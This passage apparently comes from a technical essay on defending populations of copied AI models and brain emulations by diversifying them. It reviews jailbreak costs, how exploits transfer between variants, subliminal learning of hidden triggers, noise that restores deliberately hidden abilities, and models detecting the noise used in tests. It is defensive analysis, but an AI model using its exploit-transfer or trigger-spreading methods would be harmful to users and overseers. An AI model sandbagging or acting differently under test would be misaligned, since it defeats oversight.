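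So far, the attacker has started from an arbitrary variant. Attackers who can choose will pick the weakest, and a larger population is more likely to include a very weak one. If 1% of variants are unusually easy to break, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Quality can vary widely. Ron and colleagues found no failures in 27 of their 48 programs, while the worst failed on about 1% of cases.

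People who want to misuse AI models already have this kind of choice. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four leading models. The researchers ran the same automated search against each model for a universal exploit, one that gets the model to help with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers estimated that finding one this way, if any exists, would probably cost at least $14,200.

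The average of these four figures is over $7,000, but an attacker who needs only one of the models pays $58. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest models within an attacker's reach. Variants of one template would probably differ less in strength than these models, which come from four companies that have put different amounts of work into their safeguards. Even so, the variants' average strength would be the wrong measure of their overall security for an owner to publish.

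Attackers can also prepare against many variants at once. Suppose an attacker steals 40 randomly chosen variants, tunes an exploit on ten of them, and tries it on the other 30. If it works on all 30, the attacker can be 95% confident that it works on more than 90% of the population, whether the population has a thousand variants or a billion. Having many variants therefore offers little protection against an attacker with a few dozen samples, unless an exploit that works on most variants is very hard to find or doesn't exist.

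### The cost of testing variants

Testing one copy covers every identical copy, but each new variant could have its own fault. If a variant fails with probability q per trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − q)^n. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/q, so showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Littlewood and colleagues put the number at about 4,600 for 99% confidence. An owner with 1,000 variants would need about three million trials to reach 95% confidence for each one.

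Testing the process that makes the variants would take far fewer trials than testing every variant. If the owner ran 3,000 trials, each on a fresh random variant, and none failed, they could be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But nearly one variant in a thousand could still fail every time, which would mean almost a thousand such variants in a population with a million different ones.

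Passing such tests is also weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks, and attackers have the easier statistical task. Timm and colleagues calculate that 103 trials are enough to confirm that an exploit is reliable, and an attacker can first discard most candidates after eight trials.

### The window between safe and useless

All of this puts an upper limit on the transfer rate, while the copies' work puts a lower limit on their usefulness. Let σ be the amount the owner changes each variant, t(σ) the resulting transfer rate, and U(σ) the remaining usefulness as a share of the template's. The defense works only if some σ satisfies both limits.

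Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of change halves the transfer rate and reduces the remaining usefulness by 3%, and that the owner needs the variants to be at least 90% as useful as the template. The owner can then make up to 3.5 units of change. Stopping the exploit with R = 5 in a population of 100 variants takes 2.4 units, so any amount between 2.4 and 3.5 meets both requirements. Stopping the one with R = 50 takes 6.6 units, which would leave the variants only 82% as useful as the template, below the owner's minimum.

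Nobody knows these curves for minds, and they would differ by the kind of change. A method that changes only the responses attackers exploit could lower t quickly while barely reducing U, whereas indiscriminate damage might do the reverse. Change may also make each variant easier to break. Littlewood and colleagues warn that adding a very different but less reliable program can make a pair worse than two programs made by the better method. If diversification raised each variant's chance of falling from 5% to 8%, the average loss would also rise to 8%, even if the variants fell independently.

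## Adding random noise to a mind's parameters

The easiest way to make a variant is to add a random number to each of the template's parameters. In current neural networks, light noise mostly stops exploits that barely worked without it, and heavier noise can suddenly ruin a network.

### Measuring the noise

Let θ be the template's parameters and ε an equally long list of random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variant's parameters are

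θ' = θ + σε

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. If σ is 0.001, about two thirds of the parameters move by less than 0.001. Multiplicative noise instead changes each weight w in proportion to its size:

w' = w(1 + σε)

With σ = 0.05, about two thirds of the weights change by less than 5%.

Noise with the same σ can be harmless in one network and ruin another. A toy network that multiplies its input by two weights behaves the same with weights of 2 and 3 as with weights of 200 and 0.03, since both pairs multiply the input by 6. But adding 0.01 to the second weight changes the multiplier to 6.02 in the first network and to 8 in the second. Multiplicative noise, which changes each weight in proportion to its size, would affect both networks equally.

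In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) use a similar toy network to argue that networks with nearly equal parameters may behave very differently. They also added Gaussian noise to all the weights of five image classifiers, trying eight standard deviations between 0.0005 and 0.1. For each network, they recorded the smallest standard deviation that lowered accuracy on 5,000 photographs by at least ten percentage points.

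| Network | Smallest σ that cost ten points or more | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at that σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 81.2% | 31.7% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.002 | 77.0% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 81.5% | 41.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | 82.7% | 40.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.02 | 77.8% | 19.7% |

The values of σ differ by a factor of 20, so an owner can't assume that a safe noise level for one template is safe for another. The losses at these values are also far larger than ten points, yet each network lost less than ten points at the next lower value Alkhatib and colleagues tried, which was exactly half as large. Doubling the noise therefore took RepVGG-A2 from a tolerable loss to total failure. Each test used only one random draw, so the exact figures could shift, but an owner would still want to keep the noise well below these values.

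### Light noise in language models

Large language models seem to cope better. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise with σ = 0.001, the dose that wrecked ResNet-50, to models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Many of the noisy variants did better than the original on particular tasks. To measure how common this was, they defined the solution density:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

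The probability that a random variant beats the original's score on a task by at least a given margin rose steadily with model size. The smallest models were close to a local peak in accuracy, so noise tended to make them worse, but the largest had many better variants nearby.

Gan and Isola then tested 500 variants on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The variants that gained most on one task tended to lose on others, and this specialization was stronger in larger models. The result suggests that light noise leaves a large model useful. But the copies would no longer be interchangeable, and testing one would reveal less about the rest.

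Some of the gains were superficial. Gan and Isola made 3,000 variants of a model with 3 billion parameters and let the best 50 vote on the answers to a set of grade-school math problems. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had found the right answer but written it in the wrong format, and the vote corrected the format. On another 12.3%, the vote gave the right answer where the original model had been wrong.

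Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then got similar ones without changing any weights. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. They added a fixed random number to each token's score, using a different set of numbers for each variant, so one variant might always slightly favor "so" and another "therefore". They then kept the variants that did best on sample questions and combined their answers by voting, as Gan and Isola had done.

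On a set of 500 harder math problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight noise with the same number of variants reached 74.7%, and taking the majority answer from many runs of the unaltered model reached 77.7%. In a larger comparison, the random scores and the weight noise were statistically indistinguishable for 22 of 28 pairs of model and task.

In Dufour and colleagues' results, most of the benefit of light weight noise seems to come from having varied answers, picking the good variants and voting. This makes it hard to treat the gains as evidence that the noise produces minds that think differently. However, they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, and they don't rule out that weight noise has further effects in larger ones.

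### Why light noise leaves deep flaws in place

Dufour and colleagues also explain why weight noise and random scores have such similar effects. If ℓ(x) is the list of scores that a model gives to possible next tokens after input x, then for small σ

ℓ_{θ+σε}(x) ≈ ℓ_θ(x) + σJ(x)ε

J(x) is a table of slopes showing how much each score would change if each parameter changed slightly. Using these slopes to estimate the effect of the noise is a first-order approximation, which treats that effect as a straight line. Under this approximation, the variant's scores are the original's plus a random shift.

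When noise changed the model's top choice of token, the linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes at σ = 0.001, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Light noise therefore seems to shift the model's outputs slightly while leaving the computation much the same, whereas stronger noise has effects that a linear approximation can't capture.

The same approximation suggests how well an exploit would survive. Suppose an exploit makes the template score a harmful response above a safe one by a margin M. Light noise shifts this margin by a random amount with mean 0 and some standard deviation s, which is proportional to σ. The exploit still works on a random variant with probability

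Φ(M/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If the margin equals s, the exploit works on 84% of variants. If it is three times s, the exploit works on 99.9%. Even an exploit with a margin close to zero would carry over to about half of them.

Light noise can disrupt an exploit that barely works, but an attacker who expects noise can look for one that works by a wider margin. A deep flaw, such as a strong susceptibility to flattery, would presumably offer one without much searching. Exploits that need a long conversation may be less reliable, because one different word early on can change the rest. The attacker could still start again.

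Random noise might sometimes disrupt a planted behavior. Gan and Isola discuss a suggestion by Tice and colleagues (2025) that some models were trained to underperform, and that adding noise to their weights might restore the hidden ability. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their own results, partly because one of the models that improved had fully public training data with no sign of such training. If the suggestion is right, some planted behaviors are more fragile than the abilities they conceal, but a natural weakness closely tied to a mind's ordinary reasoning might be no more fragile than that reasoning.

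### Early tests against attacks

The experiments most directly relevant to transfer are from 2018 and 2019 and used image classifiers. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* tested two randomized defenses. One answered each query with a network picked at random from a pool of 10, 20 or 50 separately trained networks. The other added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights of a single trained network. In the second case, the attacker knew the original network completely but not the noise.

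In ordinary use, the noise lowered accuracy only from 84.0% to 83.3% on small photographs and by 0.1 points or less on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Attacks with the smallest possible margin cut the original network's accuracy to nearly zero, and the noise restored as much as 69.7 points on the photographs, 66.3 on the digits and 41.4 on the signs. The gains on the photographs and digits were larger than the straight-line approximation predicts, so this noise was probably too strong for the approximation to hold.

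The noisy network did no better than the original against stronger attacks, which aimed for a particular wrong answer with a wider margin. The wider margin also made the doctored images look noticeably worse. Noise worked better against attackers who would accept any wrong answer.

In a third set of tests, the attacker could change every pixel, but only by a limited amount. At the middle setting for photographs, the noisy network got 77.5% right, compared with 43.5% for the original. This looks like a real benefit, but the test wasn't very demanding, since the original network was still right almost half the time.

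Letting ten noisy networks vote reduced accuracy in that test from 77.5% to 67.3%, probably because their random changes partly cancel out and the vote moves back toward the original network's answer, including its mistakes. If an owner wants several variants to approve anything irreversible, but all of them are the template plus noise, a majority may just reproduce the template's decision.

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, also from 2018, tried several strengths of additive and multiplicative weight noise on the same collection of small photographs but found no significant gain in resistance. Its main proposal was instead to switch off some of the network's units at random. *Breaking Transferability* reports that a later attack, which took the randomness into account, cut this defense's accuracy to 0%.

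Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) came closest to testing a population of copied minds, in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They imagined one network installed on many phones or cars, with different noise added to the weights of each copy, and likened this to address randomization. They took about 35,000 photographs that the original network classified correctly, altered them with six attack methods, and ran 128 noisy copies on them. The attacker knew the original weights but not the noise in each copy.

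As the number of installations grew, a smaller share of images fooled most or all of them. But for some attacks this share did not approach zero, and Potdevin and colleagues concluded that some images probably still work despite this kind of randomness. The average transfer rate could be low even if such images exist.

Potdevin and colleagues also measured how noise in the weights affected accuracy on unaltered photographs. Accuracy stayed above 99% with 3% multiplicative noise and above 98% with 5%. A single noisy network resisted attacks best when the noise lowered its accuracy to about 93%, give or take three points. More noise than that lowered both its accuracy and its resistance to attacks. The best defense overall was to add noise to the image instead of the weights, which was simpler and did at least as well on every measure.

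All of these attacks targeted the original network, and none was tuned against a sample of noisy versions of it, so the results are probably a best case for noise alone. Song and colleagues retrained their networks after adding noise, so their results don't isolate its effect.

### Heavier noise and damage

Strong noise is hard to use safely because some parameters matter far more than others. Alkhatib and colleagues showed this by reversing the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer of each of their five classifiers. The change was less than 2% of the overall size of each network's parameters. ViT-B/16 lost 12 points of accuracy, while ConvNeXt-T lost 82 and gave a different answer on 99% of the images.

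Researchers at Apple found that setting one particular weight to zero, out of billions, can stop a language model from producing sensible text. Strong multiplicative noise can shrink a weight almost to zero or reverse its sign. An owner could leave the most sensitive weights unchanged, but every variant would then share them, along with any flaw that depends on them.

A network may tolerate rounding of its weights much better than the same amount of random noise. Companies often store each weight of a language model in 4 bits, which allow only 16 values, with little loss of quality. Engineers choose those values to suit each small block of weights and can take extra care with the sensitive ones, while random noise is not adjusted in either way. Rounding also gives every copy the same new weights, so it adds no variety.

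A comparison with brain damage gives some idea of what heavy noise does to a more general system. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that can describe images, to name the 175 pictures in a standard clinical test. They compared its answers with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a loss of language, after a stroke.

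They added multiplicative noise to one of the model's 40 layers at a time, affecting between 10% and 100% of its units. The noise had a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0, large enough to change the sign of about 18% of the affected weights at the lower end and about 31% at the upper end. With 50 random draws for each setting, the model made about 37 million attempts to name a picture.

The mildest noise reduced the model's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Under the harshest noise, only 10% to 25% of its answers were correct, and most of the rest were invented words or no answer at all. Averaged over all noise levels, the model named about 25% of the pictures correctly when the noise was in the earliest layers, compared with about 80% when it was in the last.

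Yang and colleagues sorted the answers into correct ones and seven kinds of error. For each category, they asked whether the pictures that produced it in the patients also tended to produce it in the model. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking, the match was 0.50 for correct answers. It was between 0.32 and 0.44 for five kinds of error:

- semantic errors, such as "dog" for "cat"
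- mixed errors, which resemble the right word in both meaning and sound
- unrelated words
- nonwords that sound like the right word
- no answer

The match was close to zero for real words that only sound similar, such as "mat" for "cat", and for invented words that don't sound like the correct word. Yang and colleagues had predicted this because the model has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word.

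The resemblance is real but limited. Excluding pictures that mostly got no answer, the patients' most common kind of error on a picture was never the model's most common kind. The noisy model matched the patients much better on which words were vulnerable than on how they got those words wrong. Yang and colleagues did not test whether exploits stopped working, so their results cover only the side effects of heavy noise, but these look more like an injury than a harmless difference in personality.

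### Whether a copy would notice

A mind that could detect added noise might behave differently during tests, which would make the tests less informative. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found that language models can recognize noise in their activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes an input. That noise disappears with the input, whereas noise in the weights affects everything the network does.

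Fornasiere and colleagues showed eight models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one sentence, and asked which one it was. With strong enough noise, every model chose correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. At some of these noise levels, the models could still answer simple questions about the sentences. The highest level that left this ability intact ranged from 0.004 in one model to 0.27 in another, so activation noise has no universal scale either.

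Most of the models could also detect noise in a single sentence. At the top of the usable range, most reported Gaussian noise at least 95.9% of the time, and no model reported noise in more than 12.6% of clean sentences.

A copy might not notice noise in its weights, because it would process every sentence with those same weights and have no result from the unaltered ones for comparison. An emulation might still find out, because it would remember what the original could do. It could notice that names had become harder to recall, as people sometimes do after a mild stroke.

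### Noise in an emulated brain

Brains already work with unreliable parts. When a signal reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the synapse often fails to pass it on, and a neuron rarely responds to the same stimulus in exactly the same way twice. This gives some reason to expect an emulation to tolerate noise. But much of the brain's noise changes from moment to moment and averages out over many signals, while a connection weakened by the noise added to a variant would stay weak unless later learning made up for it. Real synapses also drift in strength over days, which is a closer comparison, but living brains have ways to compensate that an emulation might not reproduce.

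An emulation would also contain errors from the scan. If its makers knew how large these were, they could reasonably start by adding independent noise of the same size. This would increase the typical total error by about 41%, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Nobody knows whether that much noise would stop any exploits.

Testing the result would require a standard for acceptable difference, and one option is the person's own variation over time. The person takes tests of memory, vocabulary, judgment and reactions to friends before the scan, then repeats them a few weeks later. If the emulation differs from the person by no more than the person differed between sessions, the tests can't distinguish them.

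Keepers could test a variant more precisely by starting it and the template from the same saved moment in the same simulated room. Small differences would probably grow quickly in a brain, so the keepers would need to compare many runs of each. These comparisons could still miss a rare change, or a slow one such as a reduced ability to form new friendships.

Results from language models don't settle how much noise a person could tolerate, because those tests count right answers. In a chemistry test by Dufour and colleagues, random scores beat weight noise by 42.7% to 39.4%, but this was because the most common type of reaction was given as the answer more often. A person's affection for a sister or memory of a particular summer could fade without affecting any such score. Researchers can also discard networks that turn out badly, as Gan and Isola did when they made thousands of variants and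 kept 50, but discarded variants of an emulation could be people with brain damage.

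## Giving copies different training histories

Noise changes a network after it has been trained. An owner could instead train each variant differently. Fine-tuning is the cheaper method, but it leaves most of the template in place, probably including many of its weaknesses. Training every variant from scratch changes far more, but each variant then costs about as much as a new template.

### Five changes to the training

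An owner has roughly five options, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Fine-tune the template on different data, such as legal documents for one variant and nursing notes for another. Each variant keeps the template's weights with a small adjustment. In the cheapest common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay frozen and training adds only a compact correction to them.
2. Change the order of the training data. The owner goes back to the template's random starting weights and trains on the same examples, shuffled. Each example adjusts whatever the earlier ones left behind, so the networks drift apart.
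3. Change the random starting weights. Different units then take on different jobs, and the network may store the same knowledge in another way.
4. Change the data itself. The variants then learn different facts and associations as well as different ways of storing them. The owner needs a second body of data, which may be hard to find for a very large model.
5. Change the architecture, such as the number of layers or how they connect. The variants' weights no longer correspond one to one, and engineers have to make each new design work.

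Nearly all the extra compute goes into the second step, shuffling the data, because it means repeating the whole original training for every variant. Training Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million parameters, took about 300 billion tokens of text. Researchers have since fine-tuned it on 10,000 short number sequences, less than a hundred-thousandth as much text. Once an owner is repeating the original training, new starting weights require no extra compute, so there is little reason to shuffle the data and keep the old weights. Variants could share the first part of their training and split up later, which would take less compute, but they would presumably have more in common.

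### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. Although the instruction was not in its training data, the student started naming the owl as its favorite animal.

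This matters for copied minds because copies would probably learn from one another's work, and they can pass on more than preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Student models trained on number sequences from the teacher then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none with a male name. An attacker could plant a similar hidden trigger in one copy, and it could spread to others through training data in which a reviewer would see only numbers.

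These students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. A student that saw only the finished sequences needed 50 times as much data and answered in French at most 17.0% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed between models built on the same base model but not between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. They argued that the teacher and student need to share starting weights. The core of the argument is short. Suppose both start from weights θ₀, and training then changes the teacher's weights by Δ. For any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is again the table of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference,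 its weights change by

ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

Δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η|J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if x is a list of numbers and the teacher's change was a preference for owls. Over many steps, the student can pick up that preference as a side effect. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, the difference in their outputs also reflects everything else that differs between the two networks, so the guarantee no longer holds.

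Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) develop a fuller version of this argument in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and test it on small networks. They trained a teacher network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs that played no part in the task. They then trained a student network only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognized 75% of real digits when it shared the teacher's starting weights, but only about 10%, no better than guessing, when it didn't.

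*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the same requirement without the mathematics. The student needs the internal structures that link a preference to slight changes in the numbers, and two networks will usually develop the same structures only if they start out very similar.

### Passing traits between different histories

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can pass traits between models even when their starting weights differ, so an owner cannot rely on changing those weights to block it. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal and trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number sequences. They then measured how likely each student was to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with that animal. Control students learned from numbers written by models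 without the preference.

They repeated this with teachers and students that shared different parts of their history, in roughly 50,000 runs for Pythia-160M alone. The table shows how often a student's preference ended up stronger than every control's. For those students only, it also gives the median gain in the animal's probability over a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
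|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same start, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different start, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
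| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In Pythia, starting weights seem to matter more than data order. Shuffling the data cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 6.0, and changing the starting weights cut it to 1.9. Changing both cut it to 0.8, but far more runs still exceeded every control than would be expected by chance.

In OLMo, a family of larger models, it mattered much less which part of the training history changed, though using the same model for teacher and student still gave by far the strongest effect. Models with the same starting weights and different data passed on slightly less than models with different starting weights and the same data. This doesn't fit well with the idea that starting weights are special, although the OLMo tests changed the data itself, while the Pythia tests changed only its order.

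Tang and colleagues tried many training settings to find out whether transfer could happen at all, so the percentages aren't transfer rates for ordinary training. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came from long training that also damaged the student's command of language. But an attacker could search in the same way. With both the start and the data order changed, the median gain was under one point but the largest was 61.1, so an owner who looked only at typical results would miss the cases an attacker cares about most.

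The researchers also found that some Pythia models released as having different starting weights actually had the same ones, so they had to train two new models. An owner who pays for different variants would do well to check that they differ.

An earlier study, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026), found no transfer between model families. The researchers passed number sequences between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in both directions, testing preferences for three animals. The student's preference for the teacher's favored animal never rose by more than 1.3 percentage points, and it fell in four of the six tests. When the teacher and student were the same Qwen model, the student's preference for cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. They argue that the teacher's preference works like a fixed push on its internal activity, and that the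 traces this push leaves in the numbers have little effect on a network that represents concepts differently.

The two results may be compatible. Blank and colleagues used 10,000 sequences and one main training recipe, so they could have missed a small effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used a million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training on them, a student from another family, Llama, named the cat in a few percent of 1,000 answers, up from none. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences named it in 57% to 80% of answers. On this evidence, transfer between families through numbers is real but weak, and it may fail for harder traits. Dubiński and colleagues used a teacher's unrelated writing to make a Qwen student better at counting letters. The same method did not improve a Nemotron model, even though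 that model could learn the skill when trained on it directly.

Some traits also seem able to pass between models with different starting weights. According to *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a preference for a single word can pass between different base models through their shared output vocabulary, whereas a trait held deeper in the network needs both models to have the same starting weights. The animals in the Pythia and OLMo tests all had single-token names, so the shared vocabulary may explain some of the transfer in those tests.

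How the student learns also matters. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. The preference passed to students in all four Pythia conditions, with no consistent advantage for those built on the teacher's own model. Much of this transfer was probably explicit, because the teacher's probabilities included the animals' names. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer. Different histories may therefore give little protection to copies that learn from each other's full probabilities, and more to those that read only each other's finished work.

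Fine-tuning that trains the fewest weights appears to be the most likely to pass on another model's preferences. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher built on the same model. A student limited to the smallest possible LoRA correction named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also passed on preferences when given far more data. An owner who uses LoRA to make many variants would therefore want to be especially careful about training them on text that other variants wrote.

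### What this says about attacks

In these tests, different training histories weakened the transfer of traits between networks but didn't always stop it. This is useful evidence about poisoned training data, particularly if one corrupted copy writes material that others learn from. It is much weaker evidence about doctored images or persuasive arguments, which can work on a mind without retraining it. Two networks that don't readily transfer a preference for owls could still misread the same doctored road sign.

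A test that counts how often a student model names an animal as its favorite may be detecting a habit of bringing that animal up rather than a preference learned from its teacher. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. Asked for an animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The students had picked up the topic but mostly not the attitude toward it. The result was different for the color crimson, which students often named as their favorite if their teacher loved it but rarely if their teacher hated it.

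Attacks on traffic-sign and digit classifiers, by Zhang and colleagues and by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, provide better evidence on crafted inputs. Both studies suggest that the resource-intensive changes help, at least in small networks.

### How much of the template survives fine-tuning

People who want to prove that someone stole and modified their model have developed ways to recognize models derived from it. These methods also show that fine-tuning usually changes little about a model.

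Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, compared models by how they internally separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They averaged a model's internal activity over each kind of request and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. Two models score 1 if their directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Models fine-tuned from seven different bases scored between 0.68 and 0.93 against their own base, while independently trained models scored close to zero. In a larger test, the method traced all 76 descendants to the right family. Two models that others had altered to stop them refusing still scored about 0.5.

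This is worrying for an owner who hopes to protect copies by fine-tuning, because the refusal direction is part of what keeps a model from helping with harmful requests. If every variant has nearly the same direction, an exploit that gets around it in one will probably work in the others. The near-zero scores for separately trained networks are weaker evidence of different refusal mechanisms than they look, because these networks number their internal units differently. Their refusal directions would probably be nearly perpendicular even if they refused in much the same way.

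Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, avoided that problem by comparing words. They gave each model 250 fixed questions, listed the words that its late layers pointed toward, and calculated the share of the combined list that two models had in common. The share was 0.22 for unrelated models, 0.39 for models fine-tuned from one base, and 0.48 for models trained independently on identical data. After a correction for differences in vocabulary, the fine-tuned and independently trained models were almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.35. Two models with different starting weights may therefore still form much the same associations if they learn from the same text. Like the OLMo results, this suggests that an owner who pays for full training should change the data too.

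Language models can closely resemble each other internally without being related by descent. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on a common measure of internal resemblance. They separated model families better by tracking how activity changes from one layer to the next, since these changes are mostly the same in a fine-tuned model as in the model it came from.

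Attacks prepared on a base model often still work on models fine-tuned from it. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that they transfer better than attacks prepared on unrelated models. Fine-tuning alone is a weak defense if the base model is public or stolen. Retraining from new starting weights should protect better, and researchers have also tried it on classifiers that detect malicious files.

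### Schooling an emulation before copying it

An emulation's owner could probably use only the first of the five changes, by sending several copies of the same scanned person through different schools or jobs and then making each one the template for a large group of copies. Changing the starting weights would mean regrowing the person's brain from before birth. The nearest natural example is identical twins, who have almost the same genes but differ in the detailed wiring of their brains.

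Schooling could take little time per copy. Suppose an owner gives 100 versions ten years of schooling each and makes 100,000 copies of every graduate. The 1,000 years of schooling, spread over ten million copies, come to about 53 minutes each. However, the schooling might use up some of the graduates' best years, since Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience.

The literature on emulations considers varied training before mass copying as a way to raise productivity. The employer Shulman describes keeps only the best performers, and so would lose most of the variety that the training created. An owner who wanted protection could instead keep the best hundred and accept that most of them would do the job slightly worse than the top performer. Neither Shulman nor *Shulman On Superorgs*, which favors copies adapted to different tasks, discusses varied training as a defense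 against attack.

Different training histories would probably help most against exploits that depend on ignorance. A copy that spent ten years as an auditor might spot a false invoice that fools a copy trained as a nurse. But both would remember the same childhood, and a fraudster who imitated their mother's voice could probably sway either. The fine-tuned networks suggest the same limit, although a decade of a person's life may well change a brain more than fine-tuning usually changes a network.

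Differences in training exist before the copies start work, unlike differences from experience gained after copying. Keepers can therefore test each trained copy once, and resetting a tired or suspicious copy to its saved state doesn't erase its training. But they have to test a hundred trained copies instead of one.

The owner would also have to decide who writes the lessons. If one version wrote the course material for all the others, a hidden trait might pass to them along with the subject matter. Nobody knows whether this could happen in a brain, because the argument from shared starting weights assumes that the student learns in small steps toward the teacher's outputs, and brains may not learn that way. Material written by other people would remove this risk.

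## Training copies to fail differently and replacing them on a schedule

Adding noise to a template or retraining it changes its weaknesses only as a side effect. The owner could instead measure during training how much the variants' weaknesses overlap, and adjust the variants to reduce the overlap. Researchers have done this with up to eight small image classifiers, and attacks on one then rarely worked on the others. An attacker who had every variant could still fool them all, which is one reason some designs also replace the variants regularly.

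### Penalizing shared weaknesses

Ordinary training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To make variants fail differently, the owner adds a penalty for the weaknesses they share:

total loss = Σ Lᵢ(x, y) + λ Σ Sᵢⱼ(x)

Lᵢ(x, y) is variant i's loss on input x when the right answer is y, and the first sum covers every variant. Sᵢⱼ(x) measures the weakness that variants i and j share, and the second sum covers every pair. λ sets how much accuracy the owner will trade for separation.

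One choice of S uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an image, this is a list of how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, so it shows which small changes do the most damage. If two variants have gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, the penalty is the cosine of the angle between them:

Sᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ / (|gᵢ||gⱼ|)

The cosine is 1 if the same small change hurts both variants most, 0 if the gradients are at right angles, and −1 if whatever hurts one helps the other.

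In a large population, the variants' gradients can't be much further apart, on average, than right angles. If k gradients all have length 1, their sum has a squared length of k + k(k − 1)c, where c is the average cosine over all pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so c can't fall below −1/(k − 1). Two variants can have opposite gradients, but with a thousand variants the lowest possible average cosine is about −0.001. Even when the gradients are at right angles, a single change can hurt several variants at once, but it has to be larger. To hurt each of four variants as much as a change aimed at that one alone, it has to be about twice as large.

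The cosine turns out to be a poor penalty by itself. *What's in the box?!* describes three networks trained with it to classify small photographs. On images doctored to fool one of the others, they were right only 21% of the time. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a larger change can hurt two networks even if their gradients are at right angles. A second penalty measures transfer more directly. It takes a change that hurts variant j and penalizes any increase in variant i's loss:

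Sᵢⱼ = max(Lᵢ(x + εgⱼ, y) − Lᵢ(x, y), 0)

Here ε sets the size of the change. With this penalty alone, accuracy on the doctored images was 85.9%. Adding the cosine for the first few passes through the training data raised it to 96.2%.

### One fixed variant for each copy

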